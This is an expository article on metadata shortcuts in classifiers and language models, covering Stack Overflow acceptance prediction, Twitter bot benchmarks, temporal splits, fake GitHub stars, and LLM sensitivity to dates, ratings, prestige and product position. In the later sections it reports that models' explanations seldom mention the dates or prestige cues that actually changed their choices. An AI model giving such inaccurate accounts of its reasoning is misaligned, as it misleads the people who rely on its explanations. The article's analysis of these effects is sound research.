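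Votes were much scarcer on these sites, where 4% to 30% of answers had at least one upvote, compared with about 74% on Stack Overflow. In an earlier paper, *Moving to Stack Overflow*, Calefato, Lanubile and Novielli (2016) trained a decision-tree model on Stack Overflow and tested it on DocuSign. The model had an AUC of 0.71 with all the features and 0.70 without scores and delays, which shows how little votes could contribute when they were scarce. Choosing the top-voted answer gave an AUC of 0.55, so the model had learned something besides the vote rule.

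It's less clear that the model had learned to judge text. The raw text features gave an AUC of only 0.56, which rose to 0.69 when the team added each feature's rank within its thread. Comparing an answer's length with the other answers' lengths may be useful, but some of the gain could have come from information about thread size contained in the ranks.

The 2016 paper also reports that choosing the top-voted answer finds the accepted one 93% of the time on Stack Overflow. The 2019 paper reports that the accepted answer is not the top-voted one in about a quarter of resolved questions. The figures may differ because of ties. On DocuSign, the same rule found 96% of the accepted answers, but only 11% of the answers it chose were accepted, because all the answers in a thread without votes tie for first place and the rule chooses every one.

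### Comparing error rates in conflict cases

The 2019 paper doesn't give an error rate for the questions where votes and acceptance disagreed. That rate would have been a more direct test of the models' reliance on votes than their overall AUC, and calculating it doesn't require retraining. Developers can sort the test answers into four groups, based on whether the metadata suggests an answer was accepted and whether it actually was, then calculate the error rate in each.

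Suppose a test set has 1,000 answers, half of them good, and the votes indicate the wrong label for 100. One model always predicts the label that the votes indicate. Another uses only the content and is right 85% of the time in every group. A third uses both votes and content.

| Votes suggest | True label | Answers | Errors, follows votes | Errors, reads content | Errors, uses both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
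| Good | Good | 440 | 0 | 66 | 17 |
| Good | Poor | 40 | 40 | 6 | 28 |
| Poor | Good | 60 | 60 | 9 | 42 |
| Poor | Poor | 460 | 0 | 69 | 19 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **100** | **150** | **106** |

The content reader is less accurate overall than the vote follower, at 85% against 90%, but it is right in 85% of the conflict cases, all of which the vote follower gets wrong. The third model's overall accuracy of 89.4% doesn't reveal that it is wrong in 70% of the conflict cases. These cases make up a tenth of the data but account for two thirds of the model's errors.

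The vote follower may be well trained. If the content reader outputs only a verdict, without a degree of confidence, and its mistakes are unrelated to the votes, the best way to combine its verdicts with the votes on this forum is to follow the votes whenever the two disagree. The content reader is more accurate than the vote follower when the votes are wrong for more than 15% of answers. On a forum where they are wrong for 30%, the content reader would still score 85%, compared with 70% for the vote follower.

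For a single feature, developers can define what the metadata suggests with a simple rule, such as whether the answer has the most votes in its thread. For several features, they can use the predictions of a metadata-only baseline, as long as the baseline wasn't trained on the answers it is predicting.

The error rate in conflict cases may also be high because those answers are harder to judge. For example, code that fails only on rare inputs could fool both voters and a careful reader. Comparing the full model with one trained only on the text can help identify the cause. If the text-only model gets 15% of the conflict cases wrong and the full model gets 70% wrong, the metadata is the likely reason. If both get about 70% wrong, the answers are probably difficult to judge.

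### Choosing which errors to read

A cross-tabulation can only test a cue that someone has thought of. To find others, developers can sort the errors by the probability the model gave to the wrong label and read from the highest down. If a model gives a poor answer a 0.98 probability of being good, some cue probably outweighed all the evidence that the answer was poor. That cue should be easier to spot than whatever moved a prediction from 0.49 to 0.51.

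Confident errors aren't typical, so it also helps to read random samples of the other errors and of the correct predictions. Finding that 30 of 50 errors involve the fastest answer means little if 30 of 50 correct predictions do as well. Readers should judge each answer before they see its votes, because a visible score can influence them just as it influences voters. They should then count any pattern they find in a fresh sample, since someone who looks for a pattern in 50 errors will usually find one.

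Small groups make the error rates unreliable. An accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points with 100 conflict cases and about 16 points with 20.

Wrong labels are a bigger danger because they are concentrated in the conflict group. Suppose 3% of the labels in the example are wrong at random. Of the 900 answers where the votes are right, 27 would look like conflict cases, and of the 100 real conflict cases, 3 would look like agreement. The apparent conflict group would then have 124 answers, 22% of them with the wrong label, and a perfect model would seem to be only 78% accurate on it. The model's correct predictions on those mislabeled answers would also appear near the top of a list of confident errors, so readers should check the label before counting an error against the model.

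Accepted answers are an imperfect label for quality. In *Evaluating Simple and Complex Models' Performance When Predicting Accepted Answers*, Omondiagbe, Licorish and Macdonell (2022) asked ten software developers to rate answers to 90 Stack Overflow questions. The developers' top ratings matched the accepted label 84% of the time. This is only an indirect measure of label error, because a question can have several good answers. But if 16% of the labels in the example were wrong at random, the mislabelled answers would make up 63% of the apparent conflict group.

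*The Myopia of Crowds* also questions acceptance as a standard of quality, because askers seem to rely more than voters do on cues such as answer order. Calefato and colleagues acknowledge that their models predict the "fastest and good-enough answer", not the best one. Delay is a legitimate cue for that purpose, but it would be a shortcut in a model meant to find correct answers.

### Why a study of Java and JavaScript found votes unimportant

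Omondiagbe, Licorish and MacDonell (2019), in *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers*, reached a very different conclusion about votes. They used 249,588 Stack Overflow answers from 2014 to 2016, all from resolved questions with at least two answers, and trained a random forest and a neural network on 14 features, including the score, the delay, the author's reputation and the length of any code. The models were 71.7% and 70.9% accurate.

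In the random forest, code length had a weight of 0.234, delay 0.162, reputation 0.143, and similarity in wording between the question and the answer 0.124. The vote score had a weight of only 0.052 in the random forest and 0.047 in the neural network. The team concluded that votes did not influence acceptance.

The weights only weakly support that claim, because they are small but not zero and change from model to model. In their 2022 paper on the same data, the score's weight ranged from 0.032 to 0.087. The paper describes each weight as the accuracy lost when that feature is excluded. If that were literally true, removing code length from the first random forest would lower its accuracy to about 48%, worse than giving every answer the same label. It is therefore safer to treat the weights as a rough ranking than as measurements.

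Both teams find that delay is important, but Omondiagbe and colleagues interpret its importance weight in their random forest to mean that accepted answers tend to come late. Importance weights don't show the direction of an effect, so the result is equally consistent with askers preferring fast answers.

The studies could disagree about votes largely because their models used different features. Calefato and colleagues gave their models each answer's score rank within its thread, which was the strongest feature, while the Java and JavaScript models had only raw scores. Suppose the accepted answer in one thread has 3 votes and its rival has 1, while in a busier thread the accepted answer has 40 and its rival 12. Both accepted answers come first in their threads, but by raw score the rejected answer with 12 votes ranks above the accepted one with 3. This may also be why *The Myopia of Crowds*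 found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between score and acceptance.

Reputation could have partly replaced the vote score, since Stack Overflow awards 10 points for an upvote on an answer. It may also have leaked the label, because an accepted answer earns 15 points, and a total recorded after acceptance includes them. Omondiagbe and colleagues say they excluded features from after acceptance, but they don't describe recalculating reputation as of that time.

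The samples also differed. About 45% of the questions in the study by Calefato and colleagues were unresolved, so vote scores could help their models tell answers in resolved threads from answers in unresolved ones. The Java and JavaScript data had no unresolved questions. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) found that likes on the support forum for Galaxy, a platform for scientific computing, were associated with 2.64 times the odds of an accepted answer. A similar effect might explain this result. The analysis compared whole discussions, so it doesn't show whether likes help identify the accepted answer within one.

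Adding score ranks to the Java and JavaScript models would test the first of these explanations. Testing the effect of reputation would require removing it and retraining, ideally with scores that include only votes cast before acceptance.

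## What happens on other datasets and later dates

A classifier that relies on metadata can fail on another dataset or on newer items because the metadata no longer relates to the labels as it did in the training data. New posts and users have no history. Counts rise as a community grows, so an old threshold stops separating good items from poor ones. A high count may indicate one class in one group of accounts and the opposite class in another group. Platforms change what a field records, and people buy votes, followers and stars.

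The AUC of the Stack Overflow models in the previous section fell by 0.20 or more on other sites, but the cause was hard to identify. The cause is clearer in research on Twitter bots, where the classifiers' rules were simple enough to trace back to how researchers had collected the accounts.

### Bot detectors that ask one question

A bot is an account run wholly or partly by software. Researchers have published many collections of Twitter accounts labelled human or bot, and others use them to train detectors. Social scientists use the detectors to remove bots from their data before studying elections or misinformation. Some neural network detectors have nearly perfect accuracy on the labelled collections.

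Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, tested whether the datasets required such complex models. They trained a decision tree on each of 11 datasets, using at most four levels of yes/no questions and only the kinds of features that the best published model for that dataset had used. The tree came within 5 percentage points of the published accuracy on seven of the ten datasets that had one.

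On the dataset cresci-2017, checking whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake" was enough to tell bots from humans with an accuracy of 0.98. The human accounts came from earlier research on detecting natural disasters through Twitter. When people tweeted the word, an automated account asked them for more information, and the researchers treated an answer as proof that the account was human. The bots came from elsewhere, including sellers of fake followers and a campaign for a candidate in Rome. "Earthquake" is a content feature, but deleting the text would not have fixed the dataset, because another one-question decision tree that didn't use text was just as accurate.

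On twibot-2020, a rule that labels verified Twitter accounts human and all others bots had an accuracy of 0.82, 5 points below the best published model. The dataset's creators started from well-known users and followed their connections, which brought in many verified accounts. They automatically labelled every verified account human and discarded other accounts if the annotators disagreed too much. The rule's only errors are therefore unverified humans, who must make up roughly 40% of the humans in the dataset. Hardly any ordinary Twitter users were verified at the time, so the same rule would have labelled nearly all of them bots.

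For caverlee-2011, a two-level decision tree reached 0.91, and the account's creation date was an important feature. The researchers had used decoy accounts to attract and collect spam accounts for about eight months from December 2009. Twitter suspends many spam accounts quickly, so few of the spammers they caught had joined more than a month before the collection began. A rule that treats accounts created after late 2009 as bots would work well on this dataset, but a few years later it would flag most accounts on Twitter.

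The largest gap between a tree and a published model was 22 points, on rtbust-2019. The dataset's creators had identified bots by suspicious timing in their retweets. The published model used the time between retweets, which Hays and colleagues didn't have. They suggest that a simple tree with this information might have done much better.

### Training on some datasets and testing on others

If a simple rule is accurate because the problem really is simple, it should also work on other collections of bots. A random split of one dataset can't test this, because both parts contain the same cue. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake news and sarcasm detection, therefore recommends also reporting results on at least one other dataset.

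Hays and colleagues ran two such tests. They used random forests instead of single trees, so that a poor result would be harder to blame on an overly simple model. The features were four counts that nearly all the datasets had: an account's followers, the accounts it followed, its tweets, and the Twitter lists that included it. They left out the list count when a test involved yang-2013 or caverlee-2011, because those datasets lacked it.

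Most classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on another did no better than guessing. A few scored well below a balanced accuracy of 0.5, which can happen when the link between a count and the label reverses. Suppose the bots in one dataset are spammers with 5,000 tweets each and the humans have 200 each. In another, the bots are purchased followers with 20 tweets each and the humans have 2,000 each. A rule that labels accounts with more than 1,000 tweets as bots would classify every account correctly in the first dataset and incorrectly in the second.

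They then trained forests on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. The last column below gives the forests' balanced accuracy. The middle columns describe the earlier trees, which were trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Tree's levels | Tree's accuracy | Points below best published model | Forest trained on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twibot-2020 | 1 | 0.82 | 5 | 0.55 |
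| feedback-2019 | 3 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.56 |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 0.71 | 22 | 0.53 |
| midterm-2018 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.77 |
| stock-2018 | 3 | 0.80 | no comparison | 0.56 |
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.84 |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 0.77 | 9 | 0.52 |
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.83 |
| yang-2013 | 4 | 0.96 | 3 | 0.62 |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 0.91 | 8 | 0.57 |

The forest that scored 0.55 on twibot-2020 had a balanced accuracy of 0.78 on the datasets it was trained on. For caverlee-2011, the figures were 0.57 and 0.71. The four counts therefore contained a usable pattern, but it didn't carry over to the new accounts.

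Hays and colleagues plausibly attribute the better results on cresci-2015, cresci-2017 and midterm-2018 to shared data or similar methods of collection and labelling. Cresci-2015 and cresci-2017 contain the same set of purchased fake followers, so holding out either one still left some of its bots in the training data.

A detector can have a balanced accuracy above chance and still be useless. On yang-2013, which has ten humans for every bot, the forest's balanced accuracy was 0.62, but its plain accuracy was only 0.32. These figures imply that it caught about 99% of the bots but also flagged about 75% of the humans.

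Hays and colleagues tested whether the datasets differ because each covers a different type of bot, in which case a detector could combine specialists for spammers, fake followers and so on. They trained shallow decision trees to tell which dataset a bot of a given type came from. For fake followers, a single question distinguished between two datasets with 97% accuracy. For spammers, a four-level tree distinguished among seven datasets with 97% accuracy and a balanced accuracy of 0.75. Even bots of the same type therefore differed between datasets in ways that a few questions could detect.

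### What the bot study can show

Hays and colleagues infer that each dataset is simple but that detecting bots in general is not. If it were, the patterns learned from one dataset would transfer to others, and if each dataset represented the full problem, a few questions would not be enough to identify its bots. They conclude that detectors trained on these datasets are unlikely to work well on the wider site.

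They couldn't measure performance on the wider site because nobody outside Twitter knew which accounts were bots. Like earlier researchers, they treated the published labels as correct, although people had assigned many of those labels by looking at profiles. Poor transfer could therefore come partly from wrong labels or from different definitions of a bot. The datasets also span about a decade, during which the bots changed.

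The transfer tests also leave out verification status, creation date and text, so they don't directly measure how the one-question rules would transfer. A decision tree's success doesn't show that a neural network trained on the same data uses the same rule, just as a good hypothesis-only baseline didn't show that language models ignored the premise.

In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) criticise the study but agree that features tied to how researchers collected accounts are misleading and don't generalise. Cresci led the work on cresci-2015 and cresci-2017. They consider it unfair to compare a trivial tree, fitted to one dataset, with a detector meant for many kinds of bot. They also point out that earlier papers had reported poor transfer, and that the study tested only supervised methods, which learn from labelled accounts. Other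 detectors look for groups of accounts that act in unusually similar ways.

The complaint about the comparison is fairly weak, because Hays and colleagues present their trees as a test of the data and explicitly not as useful detectors. The transfer results also don't depend on the comparison. But the point about supervised methods limits the conclusion, since four counts and a random forest can't show how well a detector of coordinated behaviour would work.

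Newer detectors transfer better to other datasets. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 13 older datasets and tested them on TwiBot-2020 and Fox-2023, a collection of bots that use language models. Standard models that used only metadata had macro-F1 scores of 48% to 68% on TwiBot-2020 and 23% to 36% on Fox-2023. Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result over the two classes. A language model that used profiles and summaries of posts, and was trained to ignore differences between datasets, reached accuracies of 80% on TwiBot-2020 and 96% on Fox-2023.

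The 80% is still slightly below what verification status alone achieved on twibot-2020, although that rule was fitted to the same dataset. The new model may also have learned a version of the rule, since its training data included a collection of verified celebrities. The shortcut "verified means human" could therefore transfer too.

### Random and chronological splits

Newer posts within a single dataset can also differ from older ones. A random split hides this difference because it puts posts from the same week in both the training and test sets. A chronological split puts older posts in the training set and newer ones in the test set, which is closer to how people use a deployed classifier.

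The date can affect a result even if the data has no date column. Dubach's *Social Media Success Prediction* describes a model that combines two language models to predict, from a title alone, whether a Hacker News post will reach 100 points. Its AUC was 0.714 with a random split, but fell to 0.693 when it was trained on posts from 2022 to early 2024 and tested on posts from late 2024 onward.

Dubach traced the difference to near-duplicate stories. Several people often submit the same news within a few days, so a random split put some copies in the training set and others in the test set. The model could match a test title to a similar one whose score was in the training data. The best weight for the part of the model that compared titles fell from 0.35 with the random split to 0.10 with the chronological one. That change is stronger evidence of the effect of duplicates than the 0.021 drop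 in AUC, some of which could reflect a harder test period.

The losses can be much larger. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2023) compared random splits with splits by date on five rumour datasets. In one of them, Twitter 15, posts fall into four classes, and random guessing was 24% accurate. A linear classifier that used the post's text and facts about its author, such as follower count and verification, was 73.9% accurate with a random split but only 41.3% accurate on later posts. A neural network that also used the comments fell from 83.8% to 41.5%.

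Given only the author's profile and not the text of the original post, the linear classifier was 38.3% accurate on a random split and 37.5% on later posts. The time effect had therefore come almost entirely from the text, since different users had posted the same rumours. The profile facts were stable over time in this dataset but not very informative.

Profile facts were more predictive but less stable on Weibo 16, a Chinese collection. Without the post's text, the classifier was 88.7% accurate on a random split and 93.6% accurate on later posts, but 68.3% accurate when Mu and colleagues trained it on the newest posts and tested it on the oldest. It may have learned to recognise the profiles of news outlets, because all the non-rumours in this collection came from mainstream news sources, while the false rumours came from a fact-checking service. Testing in only one time direction can be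 misleading, since a test on later posts alone would have missed the drop in accuracy on the oldest ones.

### Users with no history

A detector can also depend on information that is missing for new users. Karnam, Kundu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Real-World Challenges in Fake News Detection*, using Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts labelled true or fake. They represented each user by a list of numbers that summarised whom they had replied to. They trained on posts up to March 2019 and tested on posts from June to October of that year. About 430,000 of the 1.6 million users didn't appear in the training data, and 18% of the test posts involved no known users.

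The team tested three neural networks, each with and without the user histories. Both versions received the text of the posts and comments. The version with histories represented each unknown user by the average of all known users.

| Users on the post | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy, text and history |
|---|---|---|
| More than half known | 0.83–0.86 | 0.93 |
| None known | 0.66–0.69 | 0.63–0.69 |

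User history raised scores by 7 to 10 percentage points when most of the users had appeared in the training data. When none of them had, history made no difference for one network and lowered the scores of the other two by 3 points each. A developer who looked only at the overall result would see a gain of 6 to 8 points and could miss the failure on new users.

The text-only models also did worse on the posts without known users, which suggests that these posts were harder to judge even apart from the missing user history. The loss of history therefore accounts for only part of the drop from 0.93. One other difference was that 41% of these posts were fake, compared with 26% of the posts where most users were known.

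Karnam and colleagues recovered some of the loss by giving each unknown user the average history of known users who had written similar things. This raised accuracy on posts without known users to between 0.72 and 0.76. A new user's history is then estimated from what they have just written rather than recorded from what they did before.

### When the same number means something different

Even when every item has a vote count, the count can become misleading as a site grows. Suppose 2% of readers upvote a good answer on a forum and 0.5% upvote a poor one. If each answer has 1,000 readers, good answers get about 20 votes and poor ones about 5, so a threshold of 10 separates them. If the forum grows until each answer has 10,000 readers, poor answers get about 50 votes, so the same threshold labels every answer good and its balanced accuracy falls to 50%. The AUC of the vote count stays close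 to 1 because good answers still get more votes than poor ones, so a developer who monitored only AUC would not notice the problem.

In other cases, the ranking itself fails in one part of a dataset. *From Veracity to Diffusion* (Savatteri, Vidal-Gorène and Cafiero, 2026) used early likes to predict which news stories would go viral on Twitter. Its data came from FakeNewsNet, which links real and fake news stories to tweets about them. A story counted as viral if the total likes on its tweets were in the top 5% for stories of its kind.

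For real news, the AUC rose from 0.685 with the likes on the first tweet to 0.907 with the likes on the first ten. For fake news, it fell from 0.661 to 0.537, which is close to chance. A team that tested this cue only on real news would have had good reason to trust it.

The gap was much smaller when Savatteri and colleagues predicted whether a story would finish above the median for its kind. Ten tweets then gave an AUC of 0.727 for real news and 0.665 for fake news. The cutoff for the top 5% also differed, at about 59,000 likes for real news and 2,800 for fake news. The totals include the likes on the first ten tweets, so part of the AUC may come from predicting a sum from some of its own terms. The comparison shows that the value of early likes depends on the type of story and the definition of "viral", but it does not show that falsehood itself makes early likes uninformative.

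A platform can also suddenly change what a field means, as Twitter did with verification. *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter used to give its blue check mark to accounts it considered active, notable and authentic, which involved proof of identity such as a photo of a driving licence. In November 2022, it began selling the mark for $8 a month without requiring that proof. One buyer impersonated the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free.

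After the change, accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies were disproportionately likely to gain the mark. A detector that had learned from twibot-2020 that verified accounts are human would now treat a paid subscription as evidence that an account is human. The verification column would still contain "true" or "false", so the detector would run without an error.

### Bought popularity

Some researchers favour metadata because it seems harder to fake than text. In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) argues that a bot's operator can have a language model rewrite every post but can't change when the account was created. On 2,432 Twitter accounts, a random forest that used account metadata had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one that used text features. When Katyal rewrote the bots' tweets to look more human, the text model's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785,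 while the metadata model's AUC barely changed.

Rewriting a tweet doesn't alter the metadata, so this experiment couldn't have lowered the metadata model's performance. The test accounts also came from the same collection as the training accounts. In that collection, Twitter had verified 46% of the humans but only 1% of the bots, and the bot accounts were on average about 1,000 days younger. Some of the high AUC may therefore come from rules like those on twibot-2020 and caverlee-2011. Katyal also notes that people sell old accounts, so a bot operator can buy one that already has a history.

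Popularity counts can also be bought. Users of GitHub, a site where programmers share software, can give a project a star, and other programmers often use star counts to choose software. Sellers usually offer stars in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched the site's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns: accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else, and groups of at least 50 accounts that starred many of the same projects within short periods.

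The team found about 6 million suspected fake stars. Real users sometimes behave like fake accounts, and fake accounts also star popular projects to look genuine. The team therefore counted a project as having a fake-star campaign only if suspected fakes made up more than 10% of all its stars and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up more than half of its new stars. This left 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts.

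No public record shows which stars people paid for, so He and colleagues checked their method indirectly. It detected 81% of the projects in a known malware campaign that used suspicious stars. By January 2025, 90% of the projects it had identified were gone from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. The high deletion rate supports the method but doesn't prove that each project bought stars, since GitHub also removes projects for malware or copyright violations. The team warns that some may be false positives.

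Fake stars never exceeded about 1% of all stars in a month, but in July 2024, 16.7% of the projects that received at least 50 stars had run a fake-star campaign. The share of projects is much larger because buyers need only one or two batches to make an unknown project look popular, while most genuine stars go to projects with far more. A classifier that treated 50 stars as a sign of good software would have approved one malware project with 111 stars, at least 109 of which the team suspected were fake.

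GitHub's own list of trending projects was harder to manipulate. Only 78 of the 18,617 projects appeared in the archive of that list, although the archive covered just five programming languages. The bought stars attracted some real attention for less than two months and then became a liability for the project. A classifier that uses star counts is therefore most vulnerable to manipulation when a project is new and has little other history to check.

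## Language models that are shown dates, ratings and review counts

A language model can rely on metadata even without training on data in which the metadata predicted the label. Developers often put an item's date, rating or vote count into the prompt next to its text, so the model receives "412 upvotes" as ordinary words. Their effect depends on the model's general training and the rest of the prompt. In experiments, a recent date or a higher rating often changes which item a model picks. The change is sometimes justified, because dates and ratings can be real evidence.

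### How to measure the effect

Retraining without the metadata is rarely possible for language models, because a forum's owners can't retrain a commercial model and its training data had no vote column to delete. But they control the prompt, so they can change an answer's vote count, keep its text the same and see whether the model's choice changes. This test wasn't possible in the study of Reddit Answers.

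The quantity to estimate is the average change in the model's choice when only the metadata changes:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y(x, m') - Y(x, m)]$$

Here $x$ is the content, $m$ and $m'$ are two versions of the metadata, and $Y$ is 1 if the model picks the item and 0 otherwise. If a model picks an answer 55% of the time when it is shown with 400 votes and 35% of the time when it is shown with 4, the effect is 20 percentage points. Assigning the counts at random ensures that answers with high counts don't tend to have better text. Unlike permutation importance, this measure doesn't require correct labels.

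The experimenter also has to balance the order of the options. A model that always picks the first of two answers will pick each answer half the time if the order is random, which looks like indifference. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of AI shopping agents, expressed the advantage of being listed first as a price difference. Being first was worth at most 3.2% of the price for models whose choices depended on price, 14% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for two models whose choices depended little on price.

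An average can hide large effects on individual items. If a label raises half the items by 20 points and lowers the other half by 20, the average effect $\tau$ is zero. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) gave language models the same 90 texts under different filenames and asked for scores. On average, the models slightly preferred texts whose filenames suggested a human author, but the filename's effect varied from text to text and was often larger than the average.

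Some researchers therefore report a flip rate, the share of choices that change in either direction. This measure can instead overstate the effect of metadata. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time when it receives the same prompt twice, it will have a flip rate of about 10% even if it ignores the metadata.

### Artificial publication dates

Website owners sometimes make trivial edits to a page so that its date looks recent to search engines. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether fresh dates also influence language models that rerank search results. For each of 129 queries from two standard passage collections, a model ranked 100 passages by relevance. The team then added publication dates one year apart, from 1926 for the top-ranked passage to 2025 for the last, and had the same model rank the passages again.

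Every model moved newer-looking passages into the top ten. The mean year of the top ten rose by up to 4.78 years, and one passage moved 95 ranks. Sorting by date alone would have raised the mean by 90 years.

In a second test, four of the models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The team dated each model's preferred passage 1980 and the other one 2025, then asked it to choose again. The last column gives the share of choices that reversed.

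| Model | Shift in top ten, 2021 collection (years) | Shift in top ten, 2022 collection (years) | Choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.24 | 2.97 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 1.32 | 1.86 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 1.40 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.91 | 4.78 | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.80 | 2.18 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.05 | 2.79 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.82 | 1.46 | 9% |

Larger models generally changed less than smaller ones from the same developer. Among pairs of highly relevant passages, however, Llama 3 70B reversed 30% of its choices and the 8B version 24%.

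These figures probably overstate the effect of dates. The top ten passages started with the ten oldest dates, so any change in which passages made the top ten raised the mean year. If random variation swapped the passages in positions 10 and 40, the mean would rise by 3 years. The second ranking also started from a different order than the first, which could have changed the result even without dates. In the test with pairs, the new date always went to the passage the model had rejected, so every reversal counted as a preference for recency. Fang and colleagues could have estimated the random variation in both tests by giving every passage the same date. Larger models may also have done better partly because their rankings are more stable in general.

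In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two answers to questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" community. One version of the prompt described the first answer as written in 2025 and the second as written in 1950. The other version swapped the labels, so any general preference for the first answer cancels out in the comparison.

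GPT-4o picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date. The shift was 13 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 32 for Qwen3-235B and 37 for Gemma 3 27B. Labels giving the author's gender shifted choices by no more than 6 points in either direction, so adding a label doesn't by itself explain the effect of the dates. But each figure comes from only 100 pairs, and most of these models are as outdated as those in the earlier study.

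The models' explanations rarely showed that the date had influenced their choices. The date never appeared in GPT-4o's explanations. It appeared in about half of Gemma's and Qwen's explanations for the Reddit answers, but almost never in those for short stories, even though it still shifted their choices by about 30 points.

### Citations and venues on newer models

Experiments with other metadata suggest that newer models are still sensitive to it. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, asked eight models to recommend one of ten computer science papers for each of 250 queries. They kept the titles and abstracts the same but swapped the citation counts, venues, affiliations and authors' h-indices (a measure of citation record) between prestigious and obscure papers.

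The swap changed 22% of GPT-5.4's recommendations, 25% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 27% of Gemini 3 Flash's. For five small open models, the figure ranged from 33% to 63%. Some of these changes could be random, since the team used each provider's default settings, under which a model may give different answers to the same prompt. But random variation can't easily explain why the most prestigious papers' share of all recommendations fell from 52% to 33% when they lost their metadata. These papers made up 30% of the candidates, so the models' initial preference for them seems to have come mostly from the metadata rather than the abstracts.

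Adding prestige had less effect than swapping it. When the team gave some mid-ranking papers elite venues and inflated citation counts, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked those papers slightly less often than chance. Chance is an imperfect comparison, because the models might have picked them even less often before the change. But across all eight models, the share of recommendations going to mid-ranking papers rose only from 20.8% to 22.8%.

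This study also found that the models' explanations poorly reflect what influenced their choices. When the prompt told the models to ignore all signs of prestige, the share of explanations that mentioned prestige fell from 32% to 8%, but the share of recommendations that changed after the swap fell only from 44% to 31%.

### Shopping agents and randomised listings

Online shops display many of the same facts as forums, and researchers can vary several at once. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that showed eight similar products in two rows of four. For each of eight product categories, they created 500 versions of the page, randomly assigning positions and badges and changing prices, ratings and review counts by random amounts. They asked three models to buy whatever would suit a typical person.

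They then fitted a conditional logit model, which gives each product $j$ a utility $U_j$ and estimates its chance of being picked as

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}.$$

The utility of a product is the sum of the effects of its position, badges, price, rating and number of reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient on rating was 4.9 per star. An extra 0.1 stars adds 0.49 to the utility and multiplies the odds of the product being chosen by about 1.63, which raises a 10% chance to 15.4%.

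The table shows how each change would affect a product that starts with a 10% chance. The figures for price, position and reviews are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
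| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving an item to the top row helped it more than an extra 0.1 stars or twice as many reviews, even though positions were random. Telling the models to ignore position removed little of this effect. Position also mattered in a plain text list, so image layout can't fully explain the effect.

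The results may not hold from one version of a model to the next. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row, but the official release favoured the top row.

### Seventeen models and matched products

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. In each trial, a model visited the pages of two similar products and put the one it judged better in a shopping cart. Some pages also included a promotional sentence, such as a claim that the product was a best seller or that more than 50,000 customers had bought it. The team tested each product in a pair both with and without these sentences.

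In the original trials, the two products could differ by up to 10 percentage points in rating and 50% in price. The team then chose new pairs with identical ratings, and later edited the pages of those pairs to make the prices identical too. The table shows, in percentage points, how each advantage affected a product's chance of being picked by six of the models and by people.

| | Higher rating, original | Lower price, original | Lower price, same rating | Promotion, original | Promotion, same rating and price |
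|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 | 76 | 13 | 53 |
| o3 | 78 | 15 | 83 | 8 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 | 20 | 37 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 | 75 | 31 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65 | 30 | 93 | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| People | 5 | 9 | not tested | 10 | not tested |

Many of the models seem to have used something like a ranked list of rules. They mostly picked the higher-rated product, chose by price if the ratings were the same, and followed the promotion if the prices were also the same. GPT-4.1 Nano instead nearly always picked the first product it viewed.

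When the team made the prices identical, the products that had been cheaper no longer had a significant advantage for any model, so the models had been responding to the displayed price and not to some other quality of cheap products. There was no equivalent check for the ratings, which were the products' real ones, so some of their effect could come from better descriptions or features. The team also chose new pairs for the trials with identical ratings, so some of the change in the effect of price could come from the change of products.

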